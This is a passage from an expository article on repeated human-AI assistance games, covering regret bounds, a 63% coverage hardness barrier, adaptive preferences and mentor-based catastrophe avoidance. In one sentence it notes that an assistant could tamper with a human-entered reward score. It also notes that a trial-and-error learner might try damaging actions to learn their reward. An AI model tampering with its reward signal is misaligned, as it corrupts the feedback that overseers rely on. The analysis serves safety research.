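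The claim that the √T rate is optimal up to logarithms rests on a game in which the human has only one action and so cannot signal her preference. Each round, the assistant has to guess which of two preferences she has. If one has a probability of 50.5% and the other 49.5%, 10,000 rounds are too few for the assistant to tell reliably which is more common. However, the proof measures regret against the full hindsight total. Guessing at random earns about 0.5 per round, while 63% of the hindsight total is about 0.32 per round, so the example does not rule out a faster rate for the 63% target.

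### Why 63% is a barrier

Suppose the owner has two signals and six equally likely wants. Response A satisfies wants 1, 2 and 3, response B satisfies 4, 5 and 6, and response C satisfies 2, 3, 5 and 6. A and B together cover all six wants. But C covers the most wants by itself, and a planner that starts with C can cover only five. Choosing k sets that together cover as many items as possible is called the maximum coverage problem. Uriel Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing more than 63% of the best coverage is NP-hard.

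Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that any maximum coverage problem can be turned into an assistance game. The items become preferences, the sets become responses, and k becomes the number of human signals. A fast algorithm that guaranteed more than 63% of the best reward in every assistance game would therefore solve a problem that most computer scientists believe has no fast solution.

In this proof, the planner knows that every preference is equally likely. A pair with a complete and correct prior would face the same barrier, so the 63% limit does not come from giving up the prior. To extend the result to learning, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give a learner random preferences from the same uniform distribution. If the learner were fast and its regret against a target above 63% grew slowly enough, at least one of the policy pairs it tried would be good enough to answer the coverage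 question.

The barrier applies to the hardest games as they grow large. In the five-action game, a planner can compare all 3,125 tables and pick the best. Many larger games may also have a structure that makes them easy to solve.

### Preferences that react to past play

The guarantee requires nature to be oblivious, meaning it fixes the whole sequence of preferences in advance. An adaptive nature can choose each preference after seeing how the pair has played. According to *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (2013), most earlier work on online learning considers only the oblivious kind.

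An adaptive nature can make the regret grow in proportion to T. In the garden with three jobs and two tools, suppose nature knows the probability of each player's possible moves each day, but not which moves they will make. The machine can do a job more than half the time when the owner wants it only if it responds to some tool with that job more than half the time. No tool can meet this condition for two jobs, because the machine does only one job a day. With two tools, at least one of the three jobs therefore gets done at most half the time when she wants it, and nature makes her want that job.

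The pair then earns at most 1/2 per round on average. In hindsight, a code for the two most common jobs would have earned at least 2/3 per round, because the least common job comes up in at most a third of the rounds. The regret is therefore at least 1/6 per round, or about 167 over 1,000 rounds. The argument depends on the two players randomising independently. If they shared a random draw that nature couldn't see, they could use it each round to choose which job to leave out of their code, and would earn 2/3 on average whatever nature chose.

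This regret is measured against the full hindsight total. A weaker target is 63% of that total. In this example, 63% of 2/3 is only 0.42, so a pair earning 1/2 meets the weaker target. With five preferences and four signals, hindsight earns at least 4/5, and 63% of that is 0.506. The same argument limits the pair to 1/2, so its regret against the weaker target also grows in proportion to T, but only by about 6 per 1,000 rounds.

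A simpler example shows why a learner that rarely switches actions is especially vulnerable. In *Online learning over a finite action set with limited switching* (Altschuler and Talwar, 2018), a learner chooses between two actions, and the adversary assigns a loss of 1 for repeating the previous action and 0 for switching. A learner that switches at most S times in T rounds has a total loss of at least T − 1 − S. Against the same sequence of losses, always playing the better of the two actions would have given a total loss of at most (T − 1)/2. Over 1,001 rounds with 30 switches, the learner's regret is therefore at least 970 − 500 = 470.

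An owner's preferences can react to the assistant even if she isn't hostile. For example, she may want pruning today because the machine has neglected the trees for a month. This breaks the assumption of a fixed sequence and makes the comparison with hindsight misleading, since a different policy would have led her to want different things. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, propose policy regret, which compares the learner's result with the result it would have had by following the alternative from the start. They show that no algorithm that sees only its own rewards can keep policy regret growing more slowly than T against an adversary that remembers everything. If the adversary's memory is limited, they can convert ordinary learning algorithms into ones that achieve this slower growth. This may work for an owner whose wants depend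 only on the past week, but nobody has yet worked it out for the two-player game.

### A total is not a safety limit

With a regret of 1,000 over a million rounds, the machine could fail completely in each of the first 1,000. The reward scale also caps the loss from any failure at 1, whether the machine fills in the pond or waters when the owner wanted weeding, and the model assumes that the pond is back the next day. A machine that learns by trial and error also has a reason to try filling in the pond, perhaps once for each tool, to find out what reward that earns.

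Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) argue in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that any regret bound requiring only the average regret to vanish assumes that no mistake is irreparable. They define each round's payoff as the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and multiply the payoffs instead of adding them. A machine with a payoff of 0.99 in every round has an average regret of only 0.01 against a perfect one, but its chance of avoiding catastrophe for 1,000 rounds is about 1 in 23,000.

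In Plaut and colleagues' model, the machine never observes the payoffs and learns only by asking a mentor what to do. They prove that, in general, a machine that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. It can do better if what the mentor does in one situation is also nearly as safe in similar ones, and if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that a machine could learn if mistakes were harmless. Its rate of asking and its extra risk compared with the mentor's then both fall to 0 as the number of rounds grows. Unlike Cohen and Hutter's agent, which also relies on a mentor to protect against unprecedented events, this machine doesn't need a prior over world-models.

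*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to environments where mistakes have lasting effects. In one example, a machine has two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and can't tell which is which without help. The paper evaluates its algorithm by comparing the machine's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, so early damage counts against the machine, unlike in Cohen and Hutter's comparison. The bound on average regret can shrink very slowly. If it takes ten numbers to describe a situation, halving the bound requires about four million times as many steps.

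The online assistance game could include a similar protection by adding asking for help or doing nothing to the assistant's possible responses. But the algorithm would treat that response like any other, and would learn about dangerous responses by trying them.

### What the human has to do

The version without an agreed code needs a reward that the assistant can see, but in an ordinary assistance game only the human knows how good the outcome was. She might enter a score every evening, but the assistant could then gain by tampering with it, as in Cohen and Hutter's keyboard example. With an agreed code, the assistant follows the table she has sent and doesn't use the rewards. That avoids the problem, but she has to do all the planning, and a person who can spell out a complete table could usually just say which job she wants.

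In both versions, she has to follow her algorithm even when it seems to work against her. Suppose her plan uses the can for watering, but the machine still weeds when it sees the can and waters when it sees the rake. If she wants watering today, she could get it by leaving out the rake, but her algorithm requires her to leave out the can so that the machine can learn the planned code. Most people would leave out the rake, and the theorem doesn't cover a pair in which she does that.

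The pair can also get stuck if each player does what works best at the moment. In the garden, if the human always leaves out the can and the machine always waters, neither can do better by changing alone, and they earn 50 instead of 80. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues note that earlier theory on how agents develop a shared language does not guarantee that they reach the best code. Their own algorithms avoid this problem because the human plans the code for both players.

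*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) relaxes both requirements in a different problem. A person is still learning how to get what she wants, and an observer sees her actions but not her rewards. If her average regret falls to zero, an observer who assumes that her latest action was the best one eventually does about as well as she does. But the observer can't generally learn how much she values the alternatives. For example, two people may both end up always taking an action worth 1, even if the second-best action is worth 0.9 to one of them and 0 to the other. The observer could copy either person but not apply maximin or minimax regret, because both rules depend on how much worse the other options are.

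An observer can infer the missing information from her mistakes if they follow a regular pattern. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, a person who in the long run chooses one action 73% of the time and another 27% values the first about 1 unit more than the second. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer can recover her rewards from such frequencies if her estimates of them become accurate over time. The observer must also know β and the sum of the rewards, since adding a constant to all of them would not change her behaviour.

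No one has yet tested this work or the algorithms for repeated assistance games with people. A first test could check whether people keep to a signalling plan while the machine is still misreading it, since that is the least plausible requirement.
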